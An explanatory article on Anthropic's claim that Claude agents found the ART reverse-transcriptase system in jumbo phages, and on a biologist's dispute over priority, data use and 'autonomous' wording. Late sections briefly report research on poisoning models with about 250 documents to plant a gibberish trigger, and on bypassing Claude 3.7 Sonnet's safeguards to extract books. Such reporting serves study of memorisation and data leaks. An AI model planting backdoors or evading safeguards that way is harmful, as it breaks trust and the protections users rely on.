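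"Autonomously" is a fair description of the 21.5-hour search, during which nobody intervened. It fits the project as a whole much less well, since people set the task beforehand, chose among the results and did the experiments. The announcement doesn't clearly distinguish the search from the rest of the work, which seems to have been collaborative. Shortly before crediting Claude with an autonomous discovery, Anthropic says that it wants to develop a way of doing biology in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process".

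The technical report has the boldest title, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, but its abstract ends with a narrower claim. Yoon and colleagues conclude that language models can detect anomalies by themselves and drive analyses "to initiate biological discoveries". This claims less than making a discovery, since people still have to find out what the anomaly is for, and it matches what the agents did fairly closely. The paper appeared on 11 October on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review.

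Journalists sometimes described Claude's role differently from Anthropic. Reuters wrote in its headline that Claude "helped discover" the system, which probably understates its part, because going by Anthropic's account, no human had pointed the agents to the array. Manney, by contrast, asked whether AI could notice something that human scientists had been "staring past". That wording leaves out anyone who might have seen the array without publishing it, and it goes further than Anthropic's own statement that Claude "appears to be the first" to notice it.

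After Mestre made his objections public, Anthropic kept the statement that its scientists gave Claude "only high-level direction". It still opens a version of the announcement page last modified on 28 October.

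## What the ART system is and what the experiments showed

ART has three parts that lie side by side in the DNA of jumbo phages: a gene for an RT, a partner gene, and a tandem repeat array that encodes no protein. Nobody yet knows what they do together. In the summary attached to its announcement page, Anthropic now describes ART as an enzyme system "whose function is still unknown".

### The three parts

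Biologists recognise an RT gene because its sequence encodes a protein that resembles other RTs, especially around the active site, the few amino acids that join DNA letters together. This resemblance is a good reason to expect ART's enzyme to make DNA, but not proof, because a gene can still look like an RT gene after mutations have disabled it. Even a working enzyme might not copy the RNA from the array, since some bacterial RTs make DNA without a template.

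Yoon and colleagues call the partner gene "dedicated", presumably meaning that it goes specifically with these RTs and isn't a general phage gene that happens to be nearby. A pairing that holds across several genomes suggests that the two proteins work together, but it doesn't indicate what the partner protein does.

The array consists of 3 to 21 units, each about 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA) long. The units are recognizably similar but give rise to distinct RNAs, so each must have a shared part and a part that varies.

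Nobody knows how the ART array arose. Tang and colleagues found that DRT10's enzyme, like DRT2's, makes tandem-repeat DNA. A similar enzyme could have written the array into the phage genome, but this is a guess.

### How far the likeness to CRISPR goes

The table compares an ART array with a typical CRISPR array.

| Feature | CRISPR array | ART array |
|---|---|---|
| Usual location | Genomes of bacteria and similar microbes | Genomes of jumbo phages |
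| Length of one unit | About 60 nucleotides, half repeat and half spacer | About 200 nucleotides |
| Number of units | A few to several hundred | 3 to 21 |
| Source of the variable parts | Often the DNA of past invaders | Unknown |
| Neighbouring genes | Usually *cas* genes | An RT gene and a partner gene, no *cas* genes |
| RNA from the array | One long RNA, cut into short ones | A set of distinct short RNAs |
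| What the RNAs do | Lead a Cas protein to a matching sequence | Unknown |

ART resembles CRISPR mostly in layout. The most important unknown is where the variable parts of ART units come from, because the source of the spacers was the clue that explained CRISPR. In 2005, biologists noticed that many spacers matched phage DNA, and inferred that the arrays had something to do with immunity. Anyone with the ART sequences could compare their variable parts with known genomes in the same way, without a laboratory. A match to bacterial genes would suggest that the phage uses the RNAs against its host, while a match to other phages would suggest competition between viruses. 张 says researchers still have to establish what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does and how the phage regulates the system.

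The length of the units is another reason for caution. A CRISPR guide needs only about thirty variable letters to find its target. A 200-letter RNA has room for much more and is closer in size to the 280-letter RNA that DRT2's enzyme partly copies. Yoon and colleagues write that their data suggest "an RT system directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs", but "directed" could mean several things. The RNAs might guide the enzyme to a target, as in CRISPR. They might be templates, which would let the phage make a set of different DNA products. Or they might help to hold the enzyme together, as DRT9's RNA does, though it would then be odd for the phage to need so many different ones.

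The guide hypothesis has a good precedent. Feng Zhang's team at MIT found the TIGR-Tas systems, which also have regularly spaced repeats. The McGovern Institute, where Zhang works, reports that the team found more than 20,000 different Tas proteins, mostly in phages, and that the systems' arrays encode RNA guides. So a repeat array in a phage can encode guides without belonging to a CRISPR system. But Zhang's team had evidence that the RNA interacts with the Tas protein, and comparable evidence is still missing for ART.

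Anthropic also has a more general argument for expecting ART to be useful. As Constantin reports it, only a handful of known systems share ART's set of features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a fairly weak reason to investigate ART, because the sample is small and most RTs meet the "copy" criterion anyway by copying genetic material into DNA.

### The RNA in infected bacteria

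The best evidence that the phage uses the array is that it makes RNA from it during infection.

To measure RNA during an infection, researchers add phages to a culture of bacteria, take samples at set times and extract the RNA. They convert it to DNA with a laboratory RT, sequence it, and count how many sequences match each position in the phage genome. Yoon and colleagues report that the array is highly expressed and appears as discrete units during infection by a *Staphylococcus* phage. If the phage copied the array into one long RNA and left it whole, the counts would be high across the entire array.

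The phage might produce separate RNAs by making one long RNA and cutting it, as bacteria do with CRISPR arrays. This would require something to do the cutting, perhaps the partner protein. Alternatively, each unit might have its own promoter and produce its own RNA, which would let the phage use some units more than others.

Constantin reports that these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Even the longest array would take up only about 2 per cent of the smallest genome that counts as jumbo, so the RNAs were nearly four times as plentiful as the array's length would suggest. The ratio would be higher for a shorter array or a larger genome. This abundance is hard to dismiss as stray copying, but the phage doesn't necessarily make these RNAs unusually fast. Small folded RNAs often accumulate because they survive longer than the RNAs that encode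 proteins.

The phage may also control the copying of the array into RNA. *Genomic and proteomic characterization of vB_SauM-UFV_DC4, a novel Staphylococcus jumbo phage* describes a phage with at least nine genes for RNA polymerases, the enzymes that copy DNA into RNA. It also has a gene for a protein that helps a polymerase find promoters, so it probably doesn't depend entirely on its host to switch on its genes. If the phage in the ART data is similar, it could time the array's expression to its own benefit.

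Accounts differ on where the infection data came from. Recul describes lab tests by human scientists, and 张 also credits the result to Anthropic's laboratory. Constantin mentions lab tests too, but attributes the 8 per cent figure to published data. Anthropic most likely combined its own results with published measurements. If so, anyone who knew where in the phage genome to look could have found evidence of the array's RNAs before the announcement.

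### What nobody has shown

The team had not shown that the RT is active, or that it works on the array's RNAs. Wilkinson and colleagues found this kind of evidence for DRT2. They infected *E. coli* carrying DRT2 with the phage T5, extracted the DNA by a method that removes most of the bacterium's own, and sequenced what was left. They found a large amount of DNA matching the middle of DRT2's RNA. This DNA was absent from uninfected cells and from infected cells in which they had altered two amino acids in the RT's active site. The second comparison matters most because it ties the new DNA to the enzyme.

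They also ran a PCR test with primers pointing away from each other, so it could produce DNA only if copies of the sequence were joined end to end. The test produced DNA from infected cells but not from uninfected ones.

The same tests would be harder to interpret with ART. Its units are already joined end to end in the phage genome, so the PCR test would give a product even if the RT made no DNA. An infected cell also fills up with new phage genomes, each with its own copy of the array, which could hide any DNA the enzyme copied from RNA. Researchers would probably need to compare the normal phage with one with a disabled RT, or mix the purified enzyme with the RNAs in a test tube.

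The partner protein is harder to study because its sequence gives researchers little idea of what to test for. Deleting DRT10's partner gene removed bacteria's protection against phages, but ART has no known effect whose loss researchers could look for. The usual test for a defence system, moving it into *E. coli* and adding phages, might show nothing if ART helps the phage.

ART might help the phage by blocking a bacterial defence, keeping rival phages out of the cell, or changing one of the phage's own genes, as the RT in *Bordetella* phages does. An RNA measurement at 15 minutes can't distinguish between these possibilities. Deleting ART from a phage and testing the phage on many bacterial strains would be more informative, particularly if the phage lost the ability to infect some strains but not others.

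According to Recul, Dario Amodei suggested that ART might eventually give biologists another method of gene editing. The enzyme would have to be active, the RNAs would have to determine where it acts, and both would have to work outside a phage-infected bacterium. Researchers have not yet shown any of this. 张 likewise warns that ART's resemblance to CRISPR does not justify concluding that it can edit genes.

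### From the September report to the October preprint

The October preprint has the same title as the September report. Its bioRxiv identifier contains the date 5 October, which suggests that Anthropic submitted the paper eight days after The New York Times published Mestre's objections, so the team had some time to revise it. But Recul, writing after the paper appeared, still describes a structure of unknown purpose with no evidence of editing, so any revisions did not change those two points.

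Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (8 October 2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to work out the structure's function in its laboratory. Anthropic's page still described the function as unknown when the company modified the page on 28 October. By then, Anthropic had dropped the words "with CRISPR-like repeats" from the page's title but kept them in the heading. It may have been retreating slightly from the comparison, or just tidying up when it moved the page from the news section to the research section.

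*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), by researchers at Google, cites the preprint. That paper is about aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to chosen molecules, so the citation suggests interest in AI agents but does not confirm the preprint's biological findings.

### The claims within "discovering ART"

Perfil writes that researchers say they have studied "those same structures" since 2022, a phrase that could refer to the enzymes or to the whole system. "Discovering ART" combines these claims:

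- Jumbo phages carry this RT. Both sides accept that this was public before 2026.
- A tandem repeat array lies beside the RT gene. One genome is enough to see it, and Mestre says that his team was aware of the repeats.
- A particular partner gene accompanies the RT. Establishing this takes a comparison of several genomes.
- The RT, the partner gene and the array form a single system that recurs across a family of phages.
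- The phage copies the array into separate short RNAs during infection. A team that already knew about the array could have checked this in published data, but Mestre's quoted remarks do not mention the RNAs.
- The system does something for the phage. Anthropic has not found out what, so if Mestre's drafts explain it, his team was ahead of Anthropic on the biology.

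## 27 September to mid-October 2026: Mestre's accusation and Anthropic's reply

Mestre made his objection public on 27 September, four days after Anthropic's announcement, in a New York Times story by Carl Zimmer. CNN followed on 8 October and the Turkish news agency Anadolu on 16 October. With each interview Mestre gave more detail about what Claude had been able to read, but in October he conceded that he did not know whether any of it had led to Anthropic's result.

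### The interview with The New York Times

Mestre told Zimmer that his team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and that it had shared unpublished information with Claude, according to Bot Mutiny. Anadolu Ajansı, reporting on the same interview, says the team had used the models regularly for the last three years, which would mean since about autumn 2023. By Mestre's dates, the team came across the enzymes in 2022, before Anthropic first released Claude to the public in March 2023, so it cannot have learnt of them from Claude.

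A draft manuscript would reveal more about the research than code would. A program that counts repeats works on any DNA sequence, so a reader might learn only that its author was interested in repeats. A draft manuscript normally names the genes, describes how they are arranged and explains why the finding is new. If Claude had complete drafts about the jumbotrons, it had most of what the team knew at the time of writing. But neither Bot Mutiny nor Anadolu gives a date for the drafts, and a draft from 2023 might not have mentioned the repeats.

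Mestre said his concern was that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". He was describing a fear, and Anadolu also quotes him as saying that he thought it important to raise the possibility. He spoke of future versions because a model doesn't permanently learn from a conversation during that conversation. Anthropic would have had to keep what the team typed in 2024 and use it in training for it to become part of a 2026 model.

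### Anthropic's statement

Anthropic answered with a short statement, which Anadolu had reported by 28 September. The statement made three points in response to different parts of what Mestre had said.

The company said that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". Mestre doesn't dispute this, since his team had not published its findings. The statement covers only published work known to Anthropic, so it is more cautious than the announcement's "first to notice", which was a claim about everyone who had ever looked at these genomes. Anthropic's statement does not address whether anyone at the company had heard about such systems informally, which is a fair question given Seth Shipman's remark to the Times.

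The second point was that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". This directly addresses Mestre's worry and covers every user, not just the Copenhagen team. Anadolu's Turkish version refers to users' "input", which could suggest an even wider denial than the English "transcripts". If the statement is accurate, Mestre's fear as he expressed it to Zimmer was unfounded, but the statement may not rule out every other way his data could have reached the agents.

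Anthropic added that its molecular biology team has no access to user transcripts. This addresses a different suspicion, that a person read Mestre's conversations and then steered the search. Bot Mutiny's quotations from the Times don't include that suspicion, but *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review article of 28 September, reports that Mestre wondered whether "Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations". The summary may have blurred the two suspicions, both of which Anthropic denied.

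### Mestre gives up Claude

MIT Technology Review reported that Mestre was stopping all use of Claude despite Anthropic's denial. Two days later, on 30 September, Martínez Ron (2026) quoted him in the Spanish newspaper elDiario.es (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*) as saying that he would leave Claude and advising others to look for alternatives.

Mestre's decision to give up the product suggests that he took the risk of his data being misused seriously, since by his account he had relied on these models for years. It isn't evidence that Anthropic misused his data, or even that he believed it had. A scientist with unpublished results might reasonably stop because he cannot check what happens to them.

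Martínez Ron also reports a bolder version of Mestre's claim to have been first, in which Mestre says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Anthropic's tool. Zimmer reports only that Mestre encountered the enzymes in 2022, and gives no firm date for the repeats before 2025. Without a publication, a 2022 description would have to be in a private document or a talk. Zimmer's Times story is safer to rely on because the remark about the repeats is a direct quotation, while "described" is a journalist's paraphrase.

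### The interview with CNN

CNN covered the dispute on 8 October in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). In an interview for the article, Mestre mentioned the dissertation drafts and analyses on his private Claude account and called his work and Anthropic's "essentially the same finding". AI companies train their models partly on text collected from the public web, which would not normally include conversations on a private account. If Claude did learn from the drafts, the most likely source would therefore have been Anthropic's own records.

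According to Recul, Mestre told CNN that he was not claiming Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and that he could not demonstrate it. Demonstrating it would be difficult because, although he can show what he gave to Claude, Anthropic holds the training data and the full records of the search.

He told CNN he thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior scientific knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. This explanation doesn't require a leak, since Anthropic's biologists could have drawn on their own expertise without having heard of Mestre's jumbotrons. They would then have done nothing improper, but "autonomously" would be a poor description of how the system was found.

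The emphasis had moved in eleven days from Mestre's data to Anthropic's wording. Anthropic's September statement does little to answer the new objection, because it addresses publications and transcripts, not how much guidance the agents received. CNN emailed the company for comment and got no response. That is weak evidence of anything, since companies ignore such requests for many reasons and Anthropic had already answered the Times.

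### The interview with Anadolu

Anadolu had based its September report on the Times. In October its own reporter interviewed Mestre, and Sabah published the interview on the 16th. Mestre said that Claude had been able to read more than what he typed or uploaded. He said that extensions, which connect Claude to other services, gave it access to parts of his research environment, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the Google Drive folders that held the team's projects.

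This means more material might be relevant. An extension can let the model look through a folder and open files that the user had not thought about, whereas someone who pastes a paragraph into a conversation has chosen that paragraph. Slack messages could also contain remarks by colleagues who never used Claude. Claude may not have opened every file it could access, and Mestre did not say which ones it had opened. Anthropic's statement, which predates this interview, refers only to "user transcripts" and does not name connected services.

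Mestre also described the overlap more exactly, telling Anadolu that the two projects shared "the same genes in the same viruses", not just similar families of proteins. Two laboratories could check this in an afternoon by comparing their lists of genes, because public databases give each gene sequence its own identifier. Even a perfect match would not show whether the Copenhagen team had noticed the array.

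Bot Mutiny's account of the Times story gives "jumbotrons" as a nickname for the enzymes, but in the Anadolu interview, Mestre uses it for a particular genetic system found in giant viruses. If the team had been using the name for a whole system, it had presumably already recognised that several parts belonged together. This is weak evidence, because the difference may have arisen in translation.

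On the main question, whether his team's work had guided Claude, Mestre was as cautious as he had been with CNN. He suggested that it might have, but said that he could not judge for certain. He seriously questioned the description "autonomous AI discovery" because Anthropic had set Claude a fairly narrow biological problem and experts had already computed the data set that Claude analysed.

Both reasons have some merit. Anthropic ruled out almost all of the database by asking for RTs, and the database's billions of proteins had already been sorted into groups. But the prepared data do little to explain how an agent spotted the repeats, which are not in the protein clusters. The narrow task does little to explain it either, unless the instructions also told the agents to look for arrays.

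In the interview, Mestre also asked AI companies to change how they treat researchers' data. He wanted clear policies on how long companies keep it, and explicit consent in place of vague default settings. He asked them to separate the data a model processes while answering a request from the data used to train it. He also wanted users to have auditable control over which connected services an agent can reach. The audit would have helped him most in this dispute, because he could have used a reliable log to check which of the team's files Claude had opened, though not what Anthropic did with the contents.

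### Priority, data use and autonomy

Mestre was making three claims, and the evidence for one of them often does little for the others.

Mestre firmly claims that the Copenhagen team knew about the system before Anthropic's agents found it. If the team's files described ART in 2025, the team was earlier, whether or not Claude had seen them. Anthropic's statement doesn't contradict his claim, because the company spoke only of published work. The uncertainty is over how much of the system the team had recognised.

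Mestre's claim about data is much more tentative. He says that the team gave Claude unpublished findings, and he is in a position to know that. He also worries that those findings influenced the result, but he is not in a position to know whether they did. Anthropic has denied training Claude on his conversations, which is one way this could have happened. If the team made the discovery first, the worry would be more reasonable, because there would have been something for Claude to learn, but that would not show that Claude had learnt it.

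Mestre told Anadolu that even if Anthropic could prove that his data had played no part, he would still call the work AI-assisted science and not a fully autonomous discovery. Some of the support for this view comes from Anthropic. The company said in its announcement that its scientists contributed only the prompt and the lab work. But according to Bot Mutiny, Yoon and colleagues describe a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was also more careful, writing that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

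All of this was public before Mestre spoke to the Times, so he was partly objecting to a description that Anthropic had already qualified elsewhere. But the second phase came after the agents had delivered their reports, so it is not evidence for Mestre's stronger suspicion that human knowledge had led the agents to the array.

### The word "stolen"

Several outlets presented the dispute as being about theft. Martínez Ron's headline said that a Spanish biologist "also" suspects AI has stolen his ideas. The "also" may refer to a mathematician who had accused OpenAI's models of using some of his work without credit. MIT Technology Review mentioned his case and Mestre's in the same article. The Indian site ThePrint, which Bot Mutiny cites, asked whether Claude discovered an enzyme or "stole" a biologist's work. Sabah's headline reported a claim of a "stolen scientific discovery".

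Sabah's article is an example of how the charge grew. Beneath the headline, the newspaper writes that Mestre implied Claude had copied his research by accessing his unpublished data. Further down, the newspaper itself, rather than Mestre, says the case raises the question of "theft". In the same article, Mestre says he cannot tell whether his data contributed. The article also dates Anthropic's announcement to 24 September, a day late, which may only reflect the time difference between California and Turkey.

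Anadolu's headline of 28 September was closer to what Mestre had said. It described a biologist who had worked on the system for four years and suspected that he had trained the AI. "Stolen" implies that somebody knowingly took the work, which Mestre told CNN he was not alleging. It also misrepresents how Claude got the material, which Mestre and his team had shared themselves during their research. His complaint was about what Anthropic might have done with it afterwards.

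## Could Mestre's unpublished data have shaped the result?

Mestre's files could have influenced the search if Anthropic trained a model on them, or if somebody at the company read them and passed the idea on. The agents could also have found ART without the files. Published research or the biologists who set up the search may have helped them, or an agent may have noticed the array of repeats, which anyone can see in the DNA. These explanations can overlap, since a model could learn about RTs from published catalogues, follow a brief written by experts, and still spot the repeats by itself.

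### Anthropic's data terms from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has different rules for consumer and commercial accounts, so what it could do with Mestre's conversations depends on which kind he had. Recul calls his account private, which suggests a consumer plan (Free, Pro or Max) rather than one his university paid for. The distinction dates back to at least 8 July 2023, when Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2023) took effect for people using its products "as a consumer for personal use". Mestre's colleagues may have had other kinds of account, in which case different terms would have covered the same research.

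Before August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumers' conversations by default. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) calls this an "opt-in" approach. A help page from July 2025, Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai*, gives the same default with two exceptions. Anthropic could train on conversations that users sent in as feedback or otherwise allowed it to use. It could also use conversations flagged for safety review, mainly to improve its detection of misuse. Older versions of Anthropic's privacy policy had a similar clause, though it is less certain that the clause goes back to autumn 2023, when Mestre's team began using the models regularly.

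The feedback exception is easy to trigger by accident. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. A scientist who pasted in a chapter and clicked thumbs-up on Claude's edits would have submitted the chapter too.

The default changed on 28 August 2025, when Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave consumers a setting that allows the company to train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had to accept or decline by 8 October to keep using Claude. For users who agreed, Anthropic would keep data for five years instead of 30 days, and it would not use deleted conversations in future training. The new terms did not apply to commercial accounts, including those sold to universities as Claude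 for Education.

How deliberately users chose to allow training is debatable. According to *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "On". In its help pages, Anthropic refers to users who "choose to allow" training. But its privacy policy, as quoted in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lets it train on chats "unless you opt out". A busy user could have agreed without noticing, which may be what Mestre had in mind when he asked for explicit consent instead of vague defaults.

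The new terms covered only new or resumed chats, but a resumed chat can be old, and Anthropic may use "the entire related conversation". If Mestre discussed a draft in 2024, accepted the setting in September 2025 and then added one question to the same chat, the draft would apparently have become available for training too.

The dates do not rule this out. Mestre says his team knew about the repeats by late September 2025, about a month after Anthropic began asking for permission, and the company announced ART a year later. Anthropic would have had to collect the chats, train Mythos 5 on them and run the search within that year.

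The Slack messages and Google Drive folders that Mestre described to Anadolu are a less likely source. Even for users who allow training, Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services unless it is "directly copied" into the conversation. This would leave out most of a folder that Claude had only searched. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a passage that Claude quoted from a file in its reply. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that the company added details about connected apps in July 2026, so users had less information about this while the team did most of its work.

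The reports of Mestre's interviews mention neither his plan nor whether his training setting was on. If it was on, the terms allowed Anthropic to train on his drafts. If it was off and he never sent feedback, Anthropic could have trained on them only through the safety-review exception or by breaking its terms.

### The scope of Anthropic's denial

Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". This is compatible with its terms, which permit it to use data but don't require it to, so the company may have left users' chats out of Mythos 5 altogether. But Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, which is about Claude models in general, lists the chats and coding sessions that users have allowed it to use among its sources of training data. It is therefore unclear exactly what the denial covers.

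"Claude" is a family of models. A claim that Anthropic has never trained any of them on a user's chat would be hard to reconcile with the fact that it has asked consumers for their chats since 2025. The statement is more plausible if it refers only to Mythos 5. Even then, it might cover all of that model's training or only the early stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Chats would probably be more useful in the later stages, which shape how the model handles requests.

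"Transcripts" can also be read narrowly or broadly. Anthropic says that it uses tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data" in the chats it trains on, so the training text may differ from what the user typed. A company could also train on summaries of chats or on practice problems modelled on them. These would not strictly be transcripts, but they could still contain the idea that a jumbo-phage RT has an array beside it.

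The broad reading of Anthropic's denial is the most natural, and no public evidence contradicts it. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by naming the model and confirming that the denial covers every stage of training, as well as feedback and anything derived from chats.

### Whether a few drafts would leave a trace

If the denial is wrong, or narrower than it sounds, some of Mestre's drafts might have been in the training data, but they would have been a tiny part of it. Training on each passage slightly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Anthropic points out that models "do not store text like a database" and cannot consult their training data after training.

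Models can still reproduce some texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and got it to reproduce entire books almost word for word. Models memorise repeated text much more readily, and these famous books exist online in many copies and quotations. An unpublished draft has few copies apart from its own earlier versions.

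*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. The small models tested memorised individual texts until they reached this limit. With more data, they retained less about each text and more about patterns common to many. Commercial models train on far more text than they could hold, so they would normally retain little of the wording of a draft that appears once in their training data.

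However, the idea that these RTs have something unusual next to them would have been enough to make an agent look there, even without the wording. Models learn facts more reliably when those facts appear many times and in different forms in their training data, and years of drafts, code and questions about the same enzymes could provide that variety.

There is some evidence that a modest number of documents can affect a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) taught models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase by adding documents to their training data. About 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion, while 100 did not work reliably. But the researchers had designed every document to teach the same response, and Mestre's material would have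 been far less uniform. A handful of drafts would therefore probably have had no usable effect, though several hundred conversations might have made a model slightly more likely to look in the right place.

### Whether an outsider could detect one

Membership inference means testing whether a text was in a model's training data. The usual tests use probabilities, because a model tends to assign slightly higher ones to the words of a text it has trained on than to those of a comparable new text. Choosing a suitable comparison is hard because some texts, such as a formulaic description of a laboratory method, are predictable to any model.

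One of the strongest tests solves this by training many extra models, some with the text and some without it. Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tried it on models with up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In realistic conditions, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test identified the training text less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Many verdicts on individual texts were so unstable that they amounted to a coin flip.

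Unlike these researchers, Mestre cannot train copies of Mythos 5 with and without his dissertation, and companies rarely let users see the probabilities that the test needs. Even a positive result would be open to challenge. Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das, Gautam Kamath and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the false positive rate of such tests cannot be reliably estimated, because nobody can rerun the training without the disputed text.

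One remedy they discuss is to plant a random string in a document before anyone can train a model on it. If the model later assigns that string a higher probability than others drawn in the same way, the document's owner can calculate how likely this was to happen by chance. Mestre would have had to plant the string before he shared the drafts. He may have done something similar by accident if the drafts contain arbitrary labels that nobody could guess.

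### Staff access

For a person to have passed on the idea, someone with access to Mestre's chats would have had to find the relevant ones, understand them, and tell the people who wrote the brief. Anthropic denies that its molecular biologists have such access. It says that by default employees cannot read consumers' conversations, except when users consent as part of giving feedback or when the company has to enforce its usage policy.

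Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes a further exception for users who allow training. A small number of people involved in model training can access their chats after software has separated the chats from the user's email address and other identifiers. A dissertation draft may still identify its author if the filters don't remove the name from the first page.

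This exception matters because Anthropic's biology group trains Claude as well as running experiments. If some of its members help train models, they could in principle be among the few people with access. Anthropic denies that they are, and nothing public contradicts the denial. A log of who opened which conversations would settle the question.

This route also requires more coincidence than training does. Training can take in millions of chats without anyone choosing them, but a human reader would have had to find one doctoral student's conversations.

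### Published research

Mestre's public work very probably influenced the search. A model trained on scientific literature would have learnt his RT categories without access to private files.

Recent papers also gave a model reasons to highlight repeats near an RT. The enzymes of DRT2 and DRT10 both make repetitive DNA, and Tang and colleagues found that features of DRT10's non-coding RNA determine how the enzyme adds each repeat. They connect this with telomerase, the RT that adds repeats to the ends of chromosomes. A model that had learnt from such papers to associate RTs with tandem repeats might well call an array beside an RT gene "spectacular".

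None of these papers describes a permanent array beside an RT gene in a jumbo phage. They could account for an agent treating the array as important, but not for any information it had about where to look. Less formal sources might come closer to explaining that. Seth Shipman's remark that many researchers knew of "these systems" suggests that people had discussed at least some of them. A conference abstract or a public code repository could have ended up in the training data even though the Copenhagen team had published no paper.

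### Direction by experts

Mestre himself thinks prior knowledge and human direction are a likelier explanation than a leak. According to Sabah, Anthropic told the agents to find "new and interesting examples" of RTs. If the brief contained little more than that, the agents had to decide what counted as interesting. A longer brief might have listed the signs that experts look for, such as partner genes, non-coding RNA and repeats. Some of the authors had already worked on bridge RNAs, so it would have been natural for them to tell the agents to check the DNA beside each enzyme.

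The direction could also have come from Claude's biology training. If Anthropic's biologists had rewarded a model in practice exercises for examining the DNA around a gene, the model could have learned to do this without ever encountering ART.

The more the expert direction in the brief or the biology training explains the find, the less reason there is to suspect a leak from Mestre's drafts. Outsiders would need the full prompt, the tools and the records of the agents' work to judge how much that direction explains.

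### Noticing the array without help

An agent could also have recognised the array from the DNA alone. Anthropic's evidence that Mythos 5 has internal signals for repeated DNA fits this explanation. If an agent would probably have noticed the array anyway, the discovery is weak evidence about whether Mestre's data leaked.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. It starts from the odds of a leak before the discovery and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

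odds of a leak after the find = odds before × (chance of the find with a leak ÷ chance of the find without one)

All the numbers in the table are invented. The starting point is a 5 per cent probability of a leak, or odds of 1 to 19, as judged before anyone heard of the discovery.

| Invented case | Chance of the find with a leak | Chance without a leak | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a leak after the find |
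|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent would probably find the array anyway | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 7% |
| Agents rarely open this stretch of DNA, but nearly always notice the array if they do | 27% | 9% | 3 | 14% |
| An agent would almost never find the array without a hint | 40% | 2% | 20 | 51% |

In the middle case, a leak could have affected what the agent chose to read, while the repeat signals bear only on whether it noticed the array. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of opening the right stretch without a leak and a 30 per cent chance with one, and then notices the array 90 per cent of the time either way. Its chance of finding the array is 9 per cent without a leak and 27 per cent with one.

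This middle case is probably closest to what happened, though the real numbers could be quite different. The agents had enough tokens to read raw DNA for only a small fraction of the RTs, so they were far from certain to reach the right stretch. An agent that did reach it had a fairly easy task, because the model is good at detecting repetition.

Many biologists use Claude, and several laboratories work in the area that a search for new RTs covers, so it is less surprising than it may seem that Claude found a system one of its users was studying. The chance that a discovery would overlap with some user's unpublished project is much higher than the chance that it would overlap with Mestre's in particular. Nobody singled him out before the search, and he came forward because his work matched.

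### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Bot Mutiny noted in early October that neither side had presented evidence that settled how Claude came to flag ART. No public report since then describes anyone running the tests below.

The easiest test would be to check Mestre's account. He can see his current training setting, and he could ask Anthropic when it changed and whether he ever sent feedback. Anthropic acknowledges that people have a right to request a copy of their personal data, but warns that requests about the training data are complicated. If he had never allowed training or sent feedback, it would be much less likely that his unpublished data reached the model through training.

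Anthropic could also search the training data of Mythos 5 for Mestre's text. A search for his name or email address would not be enough, because the company removes users' identifiers before training. Mestre would need to provide distinctive sentences from the drafts, along with the gene identifiers and labels that his team used. He might reasonably hesitate to send Anthropic more unpublished work, so an independent examiner could hold the drafts and run the search. The search would have to cover summaries and other derived material as well as the original chats. If the examiner found nothing, there would be little reason to think that training on his text explained the result. A match would show that Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 on the text, but not that the text had affected the result.

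An easier test is to ask the model and see whether it produces the nickname "jumbotrons". The examiner would use the version of Mythos 5 that ran the search, without internet access, because newspapers have printed the nickname since 27 September 2026. The nickname isn't ideal for this because a model might invent it by combining "jumbo" and "retron" into "jumbotron", already an English word for a giant screen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model trained on the drafts would produce the nickname 10 per cent of the time and any other model 1 per cent of the time. If the model produced it, the probability of a leak would rise from 14 per cent, the figure in the middle row of the table, to 61 per cent. If it didn't, the probability would fall only to 13 per cent.

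A better test would use details that nobody could guess, such as the team's numbering of its gene families or a mistake in an early draft. If the model reproduced several of these, chance would be a poor explanation. Failure to reproduce them would prove little, because models don't retain most of what they train on. Anthropic also trains Claude not to repeat personal data, which might make it less likely to reproduce somebody's draft.

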